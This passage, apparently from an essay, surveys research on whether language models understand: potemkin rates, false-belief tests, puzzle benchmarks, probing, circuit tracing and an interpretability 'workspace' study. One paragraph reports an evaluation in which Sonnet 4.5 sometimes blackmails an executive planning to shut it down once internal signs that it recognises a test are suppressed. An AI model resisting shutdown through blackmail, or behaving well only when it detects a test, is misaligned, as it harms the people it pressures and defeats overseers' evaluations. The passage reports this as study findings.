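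A person who gets everything in $S$ right must have the correct interpretation, but this is guaranteed only for interpretations in $F_h$, the ones people might hold. Suppose people only ever believed that a haiku has lines of 5-7-5 or 5-8-5 syllables. Asking whether a 5-7-5 poem is a haiku would then be a keystone set by itself. A model could correctly answer yes and still accept 6-7-5 poems as haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues call this pattern potemkin understanding, after the sham villages, and they call each string the model gets wrong a potemkin.

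In their main experiment the keystone was a definition. Seven models defined 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory such as strict dominance, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2 percent of the definitions right, or 211 of 224. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, it then had to use the concept in three ways:

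- Classifying: decide whether an example is a true instance.
- Generating: write a new instance that meets certain constraints, for example one about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
- Editing: change an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one.

The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. For classification, where a coin toss would be right half the time, the researchers double the share, so that a rate of 1 means no better than guessing. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. Undoing the doubling in the first column gives these percentages of wrong answers:

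| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All seven | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

A second method needs no human markers. A model answers a question from a standard benchmark and, if it is right, writes five related questions, answers them and marks its own answers in a separate query. In one case, Claude correctly said that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which someone at a family reunion says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers," and answered that the speaker and listener are third cousins.

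That answer is right. The speaker's father's grandfather is the speaker's great-grandfather, and the listener's mother's grandfather is the listener's great-grandfather. These two men were brothers, so their parents are great-great-grandparents of both the speaker and the listener, which makes the two third cousins. But Claude disagreed with the answer when it had to mark it. The method counts a potemkin whether the mistake is in the answer or in the marking. It also has models mark versions with a deliberate error, to catch those that approve everything. The expected mark is "correct" for the model's own answer and "incorrect" for the version with the error. Across nine models the rate was 0.62, which is again doubled, so about 31 percent of the marks differed from the expected ones.

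### How much the potemkin rates prove

Doubling the rate corrects for guesses, which is normal practice, and Mancoridis and colleagues explain it. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, suggests that the doubling serves to make the numbers bigger. The post also halves the rates for generating and editing, which had not been doubled, and so makes the models look much better at those tasks than they were.

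Its other complaints are better. Mancoridis and colleagues write that such a mixture of right and wrong answers is "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give", but they did not measure how people do on the same tasks, relying instead on selected examples of mistakes that no informed person would make. Many students can recite a definition but fail to apply it in an exam. This suggests that a definition is not a keystone even for people, and the experiment leaves open whether models misunderstand in ways that people don't. It does show that a correct definition from one of these models was weak evidence that it could use the concept.

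Experts read 40 posts from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting" and classified them for psychological biases. Claude 3.5 disagreed with the experts' majority verdict on 31 percent of the classifications, yet it made no mistakes when generating or editing examples of the same biases. It may have been unable to recognise biases that it could illustrate, but it seems at least as likely that some of the posts were hard to classify.

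Generation tasks have a similar problem because an answer can fail by breaking an added constraint. In game theory, a model might have to invent a payoff table in which every number is different and exactly three outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Gemini and Qwen failed every game theory generation task, but a student who understands Pareto optimality might well need several attempts to produce such a table.

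The formal definition also does not allow for slips. One wrong string makes $f$ different from $f^*$, so by this definition a poet who once miscounts a syllable does not understand haikus. In a further analysis, the researchers added classification questions to the keystone and found that this helped only modestly. But they credited a model with understanding only if it then got ten more questions right. A system that is right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time ($0.9^{10}$).

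Their test of whether models agree with themselves is harder to dismiss. Each model wrote either an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5 percent for o3-mini, both of which reason before answering. But R1 still got more than half of its edits wrong. Consistency is evidence that a model has a settled notion of a concept, but that notion may be wrong.

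All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Their successors might do much better, but R1's results are a reason not to assume so. R1 hardly ever contradicted itself, yet it was no better than the others at generating and editing. Until somebody gives the same tasks to current systems and to people, the rates are best read as describing only these older models.

### False beliefs and a see-through container

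Psychologists use stories about false beliefs to test whether children have a *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe and want. In one type, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, somebody moves it, and the child has to say where the character will look. In another, a container has the wrong label. In both, the child has to answer from what the character believes, which differs from what the child knows.

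The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models false-belief stories. In one, a container in the freezer is full of ice cream but is labelled "jam". Anna, who has never seen it before, reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say what she loves eating, and the right answer is jam, because she can only go by the label. To keep the stories out of the training text, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new ones. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. They also describe another newly written set of theory-of-mind tasks, on which GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people throughout.

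Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, changed the stories so that the belief was no longer false. If the container is transparent, Anna can see the ice cream, so she must love ice cream. GPT-3.5 still gave a 95 percent probability to the item on the label. When Natalie Shapira and colleagues tried the transparent version on more stories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both chose correctly only 18.8 percent of the time. Guessing between the two options would have been right about half the time, so the models favoured the label. Ullman concluded that the models probably did not have theory of mind.

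*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) changed the transparent story a few words at a time to find out where the models went wrong. Each change spelled out a step that a reader normally takes without noticing. The study used 14 stories and collected 20 answers to each.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
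| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Stating the transparency more plainly did not help. GPT-4's score rose sharply only when the story said that the character recognised the contents. The last two rows are controls. The sentence about the label puts the same distance between the label and the question, so distance explains little of the gain. The sentence about visualising also mentions the character's mind and the contents, and it produced about half of the gain.

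### Did the extra sentence reveal the ability or supply it?

The case for "supplied" is strong. Understanding minds includes realising that people recognise what they see, and with the extra sentence the model no longer has to work this out. Pi and colleagues accept that a reasoner with a robust theory of mind should make this inference unaided. The remaining inference is also rather easy. If Anna recognises the ice cream and is delighted, a reader can conclude that she loves ice cream without thinking about false beliefs.

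Yet a model that only matched the story to other stories about misleading labels should have kept answering "jam", because the label was still there and the repaired story looked no more like Kosinski's originals than the unrepaired one did. GPT-4 also responded very differently to a sentence about recognising what is inside than to one about recognising what the label says. It must have been using what the sentence meant, at least in part.

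GPT-3.5, a weaker model, was given the same helpful sentence and scored 54 percent, barely above chance, so the sentence did not simply give the answer away. GPT-4 seems to have been able to connect what a person knows, feels and likes, but it missed that a person would know what is in a clear container.

Keller and Eisenmann interpret that gap more charitably, as a limitation in the model's picture of the physical world, since a system that learns only from language has never seen a transparent bag. That may explain why the model missed the step, but anyone relying on it to predict what Anna will do still gets the wrong answer. One could test this explanation by stating the general rule once, that people recognise what they can see, and then giving the model stories about shop windows, fish tanks and glass doors. If it got those right, it had probably lacked a fact. If it needed the reminder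 in every story, its grasp of how seeing leads to knowing would be much more doubtful.

Pi and colleagues cite a finding by James Strachan and others that human participants also did relatively poorly on the transparent version. Readers may reasonably wonder why an author would mention a label that doesn't matter. Because people share this failure, it is poor evidence that models understand differently from people.

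### What newer models do with these stories

Most of these particular failures no longer occur. In 2023 most models did worse than children aged 7 to 10 on some of the harder theory of mind tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) repeated those tests on reasoning models, and GPT-5 made only one partial mistake.

They also wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, because his originals had been public long enough to enter the training text. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes "nike shoes" on it himself and then reads the label. Each changed story had two one-point items, and a model could get half a point for reasoning that came close or for correcting itself.

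| Model | Four changed label stories, out of 8 | Two stories with a moved object in plain view, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Claude, reasoning off | 5.5 | 0 |

All four models with reasoning on also got full marks on a third story about a moved object, which the table leaves out. In the two stories behind the right-hand column, somebody moves an object while its owner is out, but the owner can see it on returning. The containers are transparent in the first story, and in the second the object lies *on* things instead of *in* them. In the second, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes home. In its reasoning, Claude classified this as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

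That looks very much like a remembered pattern. De Haan and colleagues argue instead that noticing the flower is in plain sight requires picturing the room, which is hard to do from text alone. Two stories are too few to settle the matter, and the expected answer is questionable, since Adu might well glance at the chest first. No people took the test for comparison.

Results from 2025, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce from Hyunwoo Kim's group, point towards the remembered pattern. Kim's group tested models on reworded stories about true and false beliefs. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100 percent of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36 percent of the true-belief ones. At its highest reasoning effort, o3-mini scored 99.5 percent on false beliefs and 28.5 percent on true ones. GPT-4o did better on true beliefs, scoring 80.5 percent on them and 38.5 percent on false ones. A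 program that always assumed the character had a false belief would score 100 percent on the false-belief questions and 0 on the others. These models are older than GPT-5, but their results show why a perfect false-belief score means little without the true-belief score.

The same caution applies to a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). People who know where an object is tend to overestimate the chance that a character who doesn't know will look there. In all three conditions, GPT-5 instead gave a probability of almost 100 percent to the container where the character should expect the object, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini made mistakes. So if GPT-5 understands the story, it does so without this human bias. But the same container was the right answer throughout, so a fixed rule would also have given the right answer.

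*Acting* on someone's beliefs is harder to do by following a rule. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can bring about beliefs in others through planning and action. On its false-belief tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 18 percentage points below people, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 21 below, and GPT-5 about 25 above.

Games test this further, because they have no story to recognise. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer, played by a computer program, chooses whether to inspect. The program adapted to the player over many rounds, so a player could do well by anticipating its reactions. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned far less until it was prompted to predict the employer's choice before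 making its own. Its average payoff then rose from 18.5 to 27.8, about the human level.

That prompt also raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score, from 14.2 to 22.4, although the model's predictions were less accurate than coin flips. So a better score in this game need not come from predicting the opponent better. In a second game, based on rock-paper-scissors, Sohail and colleagues replaced the three moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because models have habits tied to the familiar words. The opponents ranged from one that did not model the player to one that reasoned about what the player expected it to do. GPT-5 adjusted to them and did better than the human participants.

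### Spare numbers and tall towers

School word problems rarely contain a number that the pupil doesn't need, so a model could do well by using every number it finds, regardless of the story. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* by changing the names and numbers in such problems and sometimes adding an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Remarks like this cut accuracy by up to 65 percent.

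Pupils, too, might assume that the teacher mentioned the small kiwis for a reason, so the result needs to be compared with human scores. The result also comes from older models. Newer ones have reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which makes this mistake less likely, although olympiad problems don't test whether a model ignores an irrelevant number.

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and others at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which kept the type of puzzle fixed and made it longer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, you move the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, move the largest, and put the $n-1$ back on top. The number of moves is therefore

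$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1,$$

or 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium length, but beyond a certain length both kinds failed completely. Near that point the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning instead of more.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test format had caused some of the failures. The models had to write out every move within a limited number of tokens. Some of the river-crossing puzzles, with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, have no solution, yet models were scored as failing when they didn't solve them. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves for fifteen disks, models wrote one that worked.

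Lawsen is right about the impossible puzzles. A long list of moves is also a poor measure of understanding. A solver that gets each move right with probability 0.999, independently, will get the whole list right 88 percent of the time for seven disks, 36 percent for ten and practically never for fifteen. A person who understood the method perfectly but had to apply it by hand would "collapse" in much the same way.

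But the reply doesn't explain everything. The models were already failing at ten disks, where the full list of 1,023 moves should have fitted within the limit. Writing the program is not much of a test either, because textbooks have printed it for decades. The hardest result to explain away is that Claude could make around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong within the first few moves of a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only eleven. The Apple team suggested that the web has few examples of the larger river crossings. If so, familiarity mattered more than length, as one would expect of a remembered pattern.

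A current model that can run code may solve either puzzle by writing a search program, so these scores don't show what it can do. A tester repeating the experiment today would need short puzzles with unpublished rules.

### Why a failure disappears

When a model stops failing a well-known test, sceptics suspect that its developers trained it on the test, while others credit the model with understanding. A model that has memorised the published items will fail new ones written on the same principle, but one that has practised that kind of item will pass them and still fail on related problems that nobody thought to include in its training.

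The models' results on the new label stories count against plain memorisation, since the models had not seen those stories. They still mostly failed the two stories with an object in plain view, which could mean that they had practised some kinds of item and not others. If training on Ullman's paper fully explained the results, the models should also have learned to answer plain-view stories, since the paper included that kind with the correct answers.

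De Haan and colleagues attribute much of the gain to robustness, meaning the models now more reliably find answers they could already reach. Claude with its reasoning off said Jake would expect shoes in the box he had filled with toys. When asked why, it worked out that he had put the toys there and written the label himself. On this view, the early failures were partly failures of performance, and Ullman's conclusion was too strong. This explanation is less convincing for the flower on the suitcase, where Claude reasoned at length and still failed to give the expected answer.

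Practising on a test does not rule out understanding, either. A pupil may come to understand mechanics by working through ten years of past papers, and we find out whether she has by giving her a problem that wasn't in them. When testing a model, the tester has to keep such problems private, because a published one may be in the next model's training text. Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their literary examples from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. The homework company could similarly have a physics teacher write a few new puzzles before each test, some where the famous answer is right and some where it is wrong.

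## Looking inside the model for what the answers rest on

Suppose two assistants get all of the physics teacher's new puzzles right. One may work out where the air goes, while the other may have been trained on so many kinds of puzzle that every new one resembles an earlier one. The teacher can't tell them apart by their answers, just as she couldn't tell LOOK-UP from EQUATION by asking only about times in LOOK-UP's table. She could keep writing puzzles until one assistant fails, but she would have to guess which puzzle it would fail.

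Looking inside a model can also help to show how much the supervisor contributed. Suppose the model registers that the jar is sealed, and bases its answer on this, whether it is speaking as a physics teacher, as a general assistant or with no instructions at all. Then none of those instructions supplied the step. (Training may have supplied it, and a step that appears under every frame may still depend on something the frames share, such as the word "sealed".)

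Researchers examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. These change from one text to the next, unlike the model's weights. Anyone with enough computing power can record the activations of a model with public weights. For a model like Claude, usually only the developer can, so the homework company would have to rely on the developer's own studies.

### Probing

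A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property of the text from the activations. To find out whether a model registers that a container is sealed, they run it on many puzzles that they have labelled "sealed" or "open" and record the vector $x$ from one layer. They then look for weights $w$ and a number $b$ such that

$$w \cdot x + b$$

is positive for the sealed containers and negative for the open ones. If the vector had only three numbers, (2, 5, 1), and the probe had learned $w = (0, 1, -1)$ and $b = -2$, the score would be 5 − 1 − 2 = 2, and the probe would report a sealed container. The real test is whether it also works on puzzles that played no part in its training.

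Researchers need to choose the labelled examples carefully. If every sealed container is a glass jar and every open one a wire cage, the probe may learn to tell glass from wire rather than sealed from open. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of a probe for politicians that detects people in general because the researchers chose the wrong contrasting texts.

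A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The information could be like a thermometer on the outside of an oven, whose reading tracks how brown the bread is but doesn't affect the baking.

### Intervention

Researchers test whether the model uses a piece of information by changing the activation and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. If $v$ is the direction that represents a concept, they can replace the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where a positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it.

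In 2024 a team at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's internal activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in descriptions in several languages. It responded less strongly to other landmarks. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge and, when asked about its physical form, said it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

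So the direction can drive what the model writes. But the model never reaches ten times the maximum by itself, and pushing hard enough along any of many directions will disturb a network. The evidence is more convincing when researchers replace one concept with another at ordinary strength and the model gives the specific answer that fits the replacement.

### A game board and a street map

Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with Othello, a game on an eight-by-eight board in which a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own and flips them. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly give the colour of each disc. The researchers trained a small language model on only such lists, and it learned to produce legal moves. They had left every game with a certain opening, a quarter of all possible games, out of the training data, and the model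 still produced legal moves in those games.

Li's team then trained probes to read the state of each square. Linear probes made many errors, but more complicated ones were wrong as little as 1.7 percent of the time. That result was open to doubt, because a powerful enough probe could be working out the board by itself. Neel Nanda and colleagues later trained linear probes to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", and the probes recovered almost every square. The labels matter because a disc is black if it is mine on black's turn or yours on white's, and no single weighted sum can express that combination.

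Both teams also edited the board inside the model, for instance by changing a black disc to white. The model then produced moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. This is strong evidence that the model had been using the board to choose its moves, although neither its prompts nor its training data described the board.

There is weaker evidence that the model arranges the squares in space as a player sees them. The directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, but Li's team found a fainter pattern of the same kind when they trained probes on random mixtures of the moves, so the probing method may produce some of the pattern. Beckmann and Queloz also report that the model seemed to rely less on its board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were enough once few squares were left.

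Keyon Vafa's model of New York taxi routes, described at the start, seems to point the other way, since its nearly perfect routes implied an impossible street map. But Vafa's team worked out that map from the model's routes rather than its activations, so the two experiments measure different things. An Othello probe reads where the discs are at one moment, while the taxi experiment tests whether everything the model produces is consistent. For example, if two routes end at the same corner, a system with a sound map must allow the same turns after both. A model could represent which corner the taxi has reached and still have an incoherent map of the streets beyond it.

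Othello may also be easier to learn than Manhattan, because the same short rule applies to every square, whereas a model has to learn a city's one-way streets and dead ends more or less one by one. The Othello result shows that training on sequences can produce a world model that guides behaviour, and the taxi result shows that near-perfect answers don't guarantee one. Anyone judging another system would have to check whether it has such a model.

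### Circuit tracing: Dallas, Texas, Austin

Probing requires researchers to decide in advance what to look for, whereas circuit tracing starts from a single answer and works back through the steps that led to it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace parts of the network with a more interpretable component trained to imitate those parts. They can then graph which pieces influenced which others in producing the answer.

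Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, Dallas led to Texas, and Texas and the request for a capital together led to Austin. When the researchers replaced Texas with California inside the model, it answered "Sacramento". The question did not mention Texas, so the questioner had not supplied the middle step.

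The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, as one would expect of a model that has often seen the two names together. So Claude was reasoning and remembering at the same time.

A graph describes the imitation, which may differ from the real network, so the researchers also intervened in Claude itself. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so finding the step through Texas in this question doesn't show that the model would take a similar step in every question about cities and states, or under another frame.

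### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining several parallel calculations. One gives a total of roughly 92, another gives the last digit as 5, and a third gives the last two digits as 95. The first two would almost be enough on their own, since 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the one, add the tens. That method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. It had learned to add and to explain addition as separate skills. Its explanation is poor evidence of how it reached its answer, as was the reasoning in which models left out the hints.

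An unusual method of adding doesn't by itself show a lack of understanding, since people also add in different ways. To add 59 and 36, a shopper might add 60 and 36 and subtract 1, while someone trained on an abacus might move imaginary beads, and we would say that both understand addition. Parts of Claude's method aren't even very unusual. Beckmann and Queloz point out that working out the last digit and then the last two resembles carrying.

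The two methods still differ in a way that matters to someone relying on the answers. The school method is a single rule that works for numbers of any length, and a pupil who understands it can explain why ten ones make a ten. Combining an estimate with a last digit works only while the estimate is good. If a system used only those two calculations and its estimate slipped from 92 to 89, it would answer 85, the nearest number ending in 5. A pupil who forgets to carry the one also gets 85. Reminding her to carry would correct her mistake, but the same reminder might not improve the system's estimate.

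On an ability-based account, Claude understands addition for whatever range of sums it reliably gets right. Whether it does on a model-based account depends on whether a collection of partial methods counts as the right internal process. It is hard to argue that the whole process matches how humans add, though some parts may.

### Words the model is ready to say

Circuit tracing explains one answer at a time. In July 2026 Anthropic published a more general study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

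Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation in a middle layer would affect what the model says at that point or later. In any one text, this effect depends partly on the topic at hand. The researchers therefore average it over many positions in a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

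Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activation in the last layer at the same position or a later one. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. The top tokens are the words the activation generally disposes the model to say.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swaps took effect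 earlier in the network than swaps of the answers themselves, so the "spider" part of the activation didn't simply contain the answer 8.

These representations make up only a small part of the activations, never more than about a tenth of their variance, but some kinds of task depend on them heavily. In one experiment the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside it:

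| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway, where it does | Yes | Yes |

All five tasks require information about the language, but only the first three depend on the part the model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues compare this part to the global workspace in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, a small amount of information becomes available to many brain processes at once, while most processing happens outside the workspace.

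When they suppressed the strongest of these representations throughout a text, the model could still classify sentiment and pick answers out of a passage, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell close to zero. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its steps. A test that allows only a one-word answer therefore prevents the model from using written steps in place of its internal workspace.

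### What the lens misses

The lens can only show concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and the researchers can't make sense of some of the lists. It also finds little in roughly the first third of the network, and they don't know whether this is because of the model or a flaw in the lens.

A word's absence from the list is also weak evidence. The model can break lines of text at about the right width without any numbers appearing on the list, but numbers do appear when someone asks how long a line is. The question therefore affects what a researcher finds, and one who looked only during the line-breaking task might wrongly conclude that the model had no count.

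The study comes from the company that makes the model, although outsiders had some influence on it. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, write that the report was still being revised, partly in response to their queries, while they discussed it with one of its authors. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the findings don't establish whether Claude has subjective experiences.

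### When the role changes

If a model plays someone who believes that the Earth is flat, does its own representation of the Earth's shape change, or only what it says? Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work relevant to this question, in which the same internal directions represented an emotion whether it belonged to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. That representation stayed the same when the speaker changed, though it was of an emotion rather than a fact.

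Their own experiments on role play used 40 characters, from a demon to a poet. At the start of the assistant's turn, the words "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high on the list, but not when the model was speaking as Claude, or in the base model with the same texts. The assistant model seems to keep track of the fact that it is playing a part, but it could still lose track of the facts that the part contradicts.

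In another experiment, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply themselves, using a false statement such as the wrong capital of a country. Words like "false" and "despite" then appeared on the list, and the model nearly always corrected the statement or ended its turn. So the correct fact still had an effect after the reply had contradicted it. But the researchers had not asked the model to play a role that called for the mistake.

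Researchers could test this directly by training a probe to tell true statements from false ones while the model speaks as an ordinary assistant, then applying it while the model plays the flat-earther. If the probe still marks "the Earth is flat" as false, the role has probably changed only the answer. If it now marks the sentence as true, the role may have changed how the model represents the fact, or the probe may have learned something about the assistant's style. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by reversing the direction that the probe found and checking whether the model's answers change under both roles.

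Some representations clearly depend on training the model to be an assistant. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the lens's word list for the assistant model included "unsafe" and "dangerous" while the model was still processing the message. At the same point, the list for the base model had words such as "pain" and "now". The base model may well have had the medical information, but its list contained no sign of the warning there.

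A test is also a frame that the model can recognise. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared on the list. The model blackmailed the executive in none of 180 runs. With those words suppressed, it did so in 13 of 180, and the share of runs in which its output called the scenario a test fell from 71 percent to 3 percent. It still declined in most runs, so recognising the test explains only part of its good behaviour.

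### Three kinds of machine understanding

Beckmann and Queloz argue that findings like these make it possible to replace the yes-or-no question with a graded one. They distinguish three kinds, according to what the system connects:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing, as when one direction responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, in other languages and in pictures.
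- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, and keeps them up to date when things change. The Othello board is their main example.
- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a rule that links them.

Their best case of the third kind is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition that wraps round after 112, as a clock wraps round after 12. In this arithmetic, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. The network first memorised its training examples but failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent.

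By then it was treating numbers as rotations of a circle. To add $a$ and $b$, it gave each possible answer $c$ a score that depends on

$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of times the circle turns as the numbers run from 0 to 112. Every term equals 1 when $c$ is correct. With $k = 1$ alone, the neighbouring answer 12 would score 0.998, which is almost as good as 13. With $k = 20$ it would score only 0.44, but some answers further away would then score well. The network combined five values of $k$, so that only the correct answer scored highly on all of them.

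This comes about as close to finding EQUATION inside a network as anyone could hope. But the network had a single layer and learned only this one kind of sum. Large language models also use several repeating patterns when they add, but combine them with estimates and other shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which run in parallel and vary greatly in quality. People also rely on shortcuts, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can override them and look for a few principles that explain a great deal, whereas language models have no comparable drive towards simplicity.

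### A representation that doesn't guide the answer

Someone could accept all these findings and still object that a representation isn't understanding if it fails to guide behaviour, as with the person who had the law of gravitation in their brain but constantly misapplied it. Beckmann and Queloz largely agree, since they count something as a representation only if it helps cause the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A probe alone can't show that this condition is met, but the edits to the Othello board do.

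It is harder to say *how often* a representation has to guide behaviour. "Spanish" was on the list while Claude continued the Spanish passage, but swapping it made no difference to the continuation. The same representation did determine the answer when someone asked for an author or a currency. So a claim that a representation guides behaviour on one task has to be tested by intervening on that task.

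Logic is a more troubling case. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that handles the form of an argument correctly whatever the argument is about. Yet the models are less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; so some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about apples and fruit, because the strange content triggers other mechanisms that outweigh the correct one. People also judge arguments partly by whether the conclusion is believable, so models and people differ less here than it might seem. But a person who knows some logic can notice the mistake and set the content aside.

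Finding the logic circuit shows that the model can follow the form of an argument. To learn whether it will do so in a contract or a diagnosis, someone judging the model has to count how often that circuit, rather than the others, determines the answer, and under which frames.

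## From test result to a judgement of competence

The homework company has tested its assistant and now has to tell schools what it is good for. A teacher cannot tell from a score on fifty puzzles whether a tired twelve-year-old will get a correct explanation from the assistant. To judge that, the company has to specify who will use it and how. A randomised trial of medical advice shows how much can depend on these details.

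### Medical advice with and without the public

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford circulated the trial as a preprint in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026. They worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and a panel of doctors decided the right course of action for each. The researchers first gave the full scenarios to three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R. They then asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong in the scenarios and what to do. Some talked to a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly Google.

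Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the models on their own identified the condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 percent, which was no better than the control group.

Comparison with the control group shows that the chatbots added nothing, on average, to what people could manage with a search engine. Without that comparison, 34.5 percent might only mean that the scenarios were hard for people with no medical training.

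Adding a human lowered accuracy by about 60 points on naming the condition but only about 12 on choosing what to do, because the models alone were already choosing the wrong action in more than four cases out of ten. So users are not entirely to blame for the wrong choices of action. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at Mass General Brigham, suggests in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* that models train mainly on textbooks and case reports and get much less of the free-form decision-making that doctors learn on the job.

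### Where the conversations went wrong

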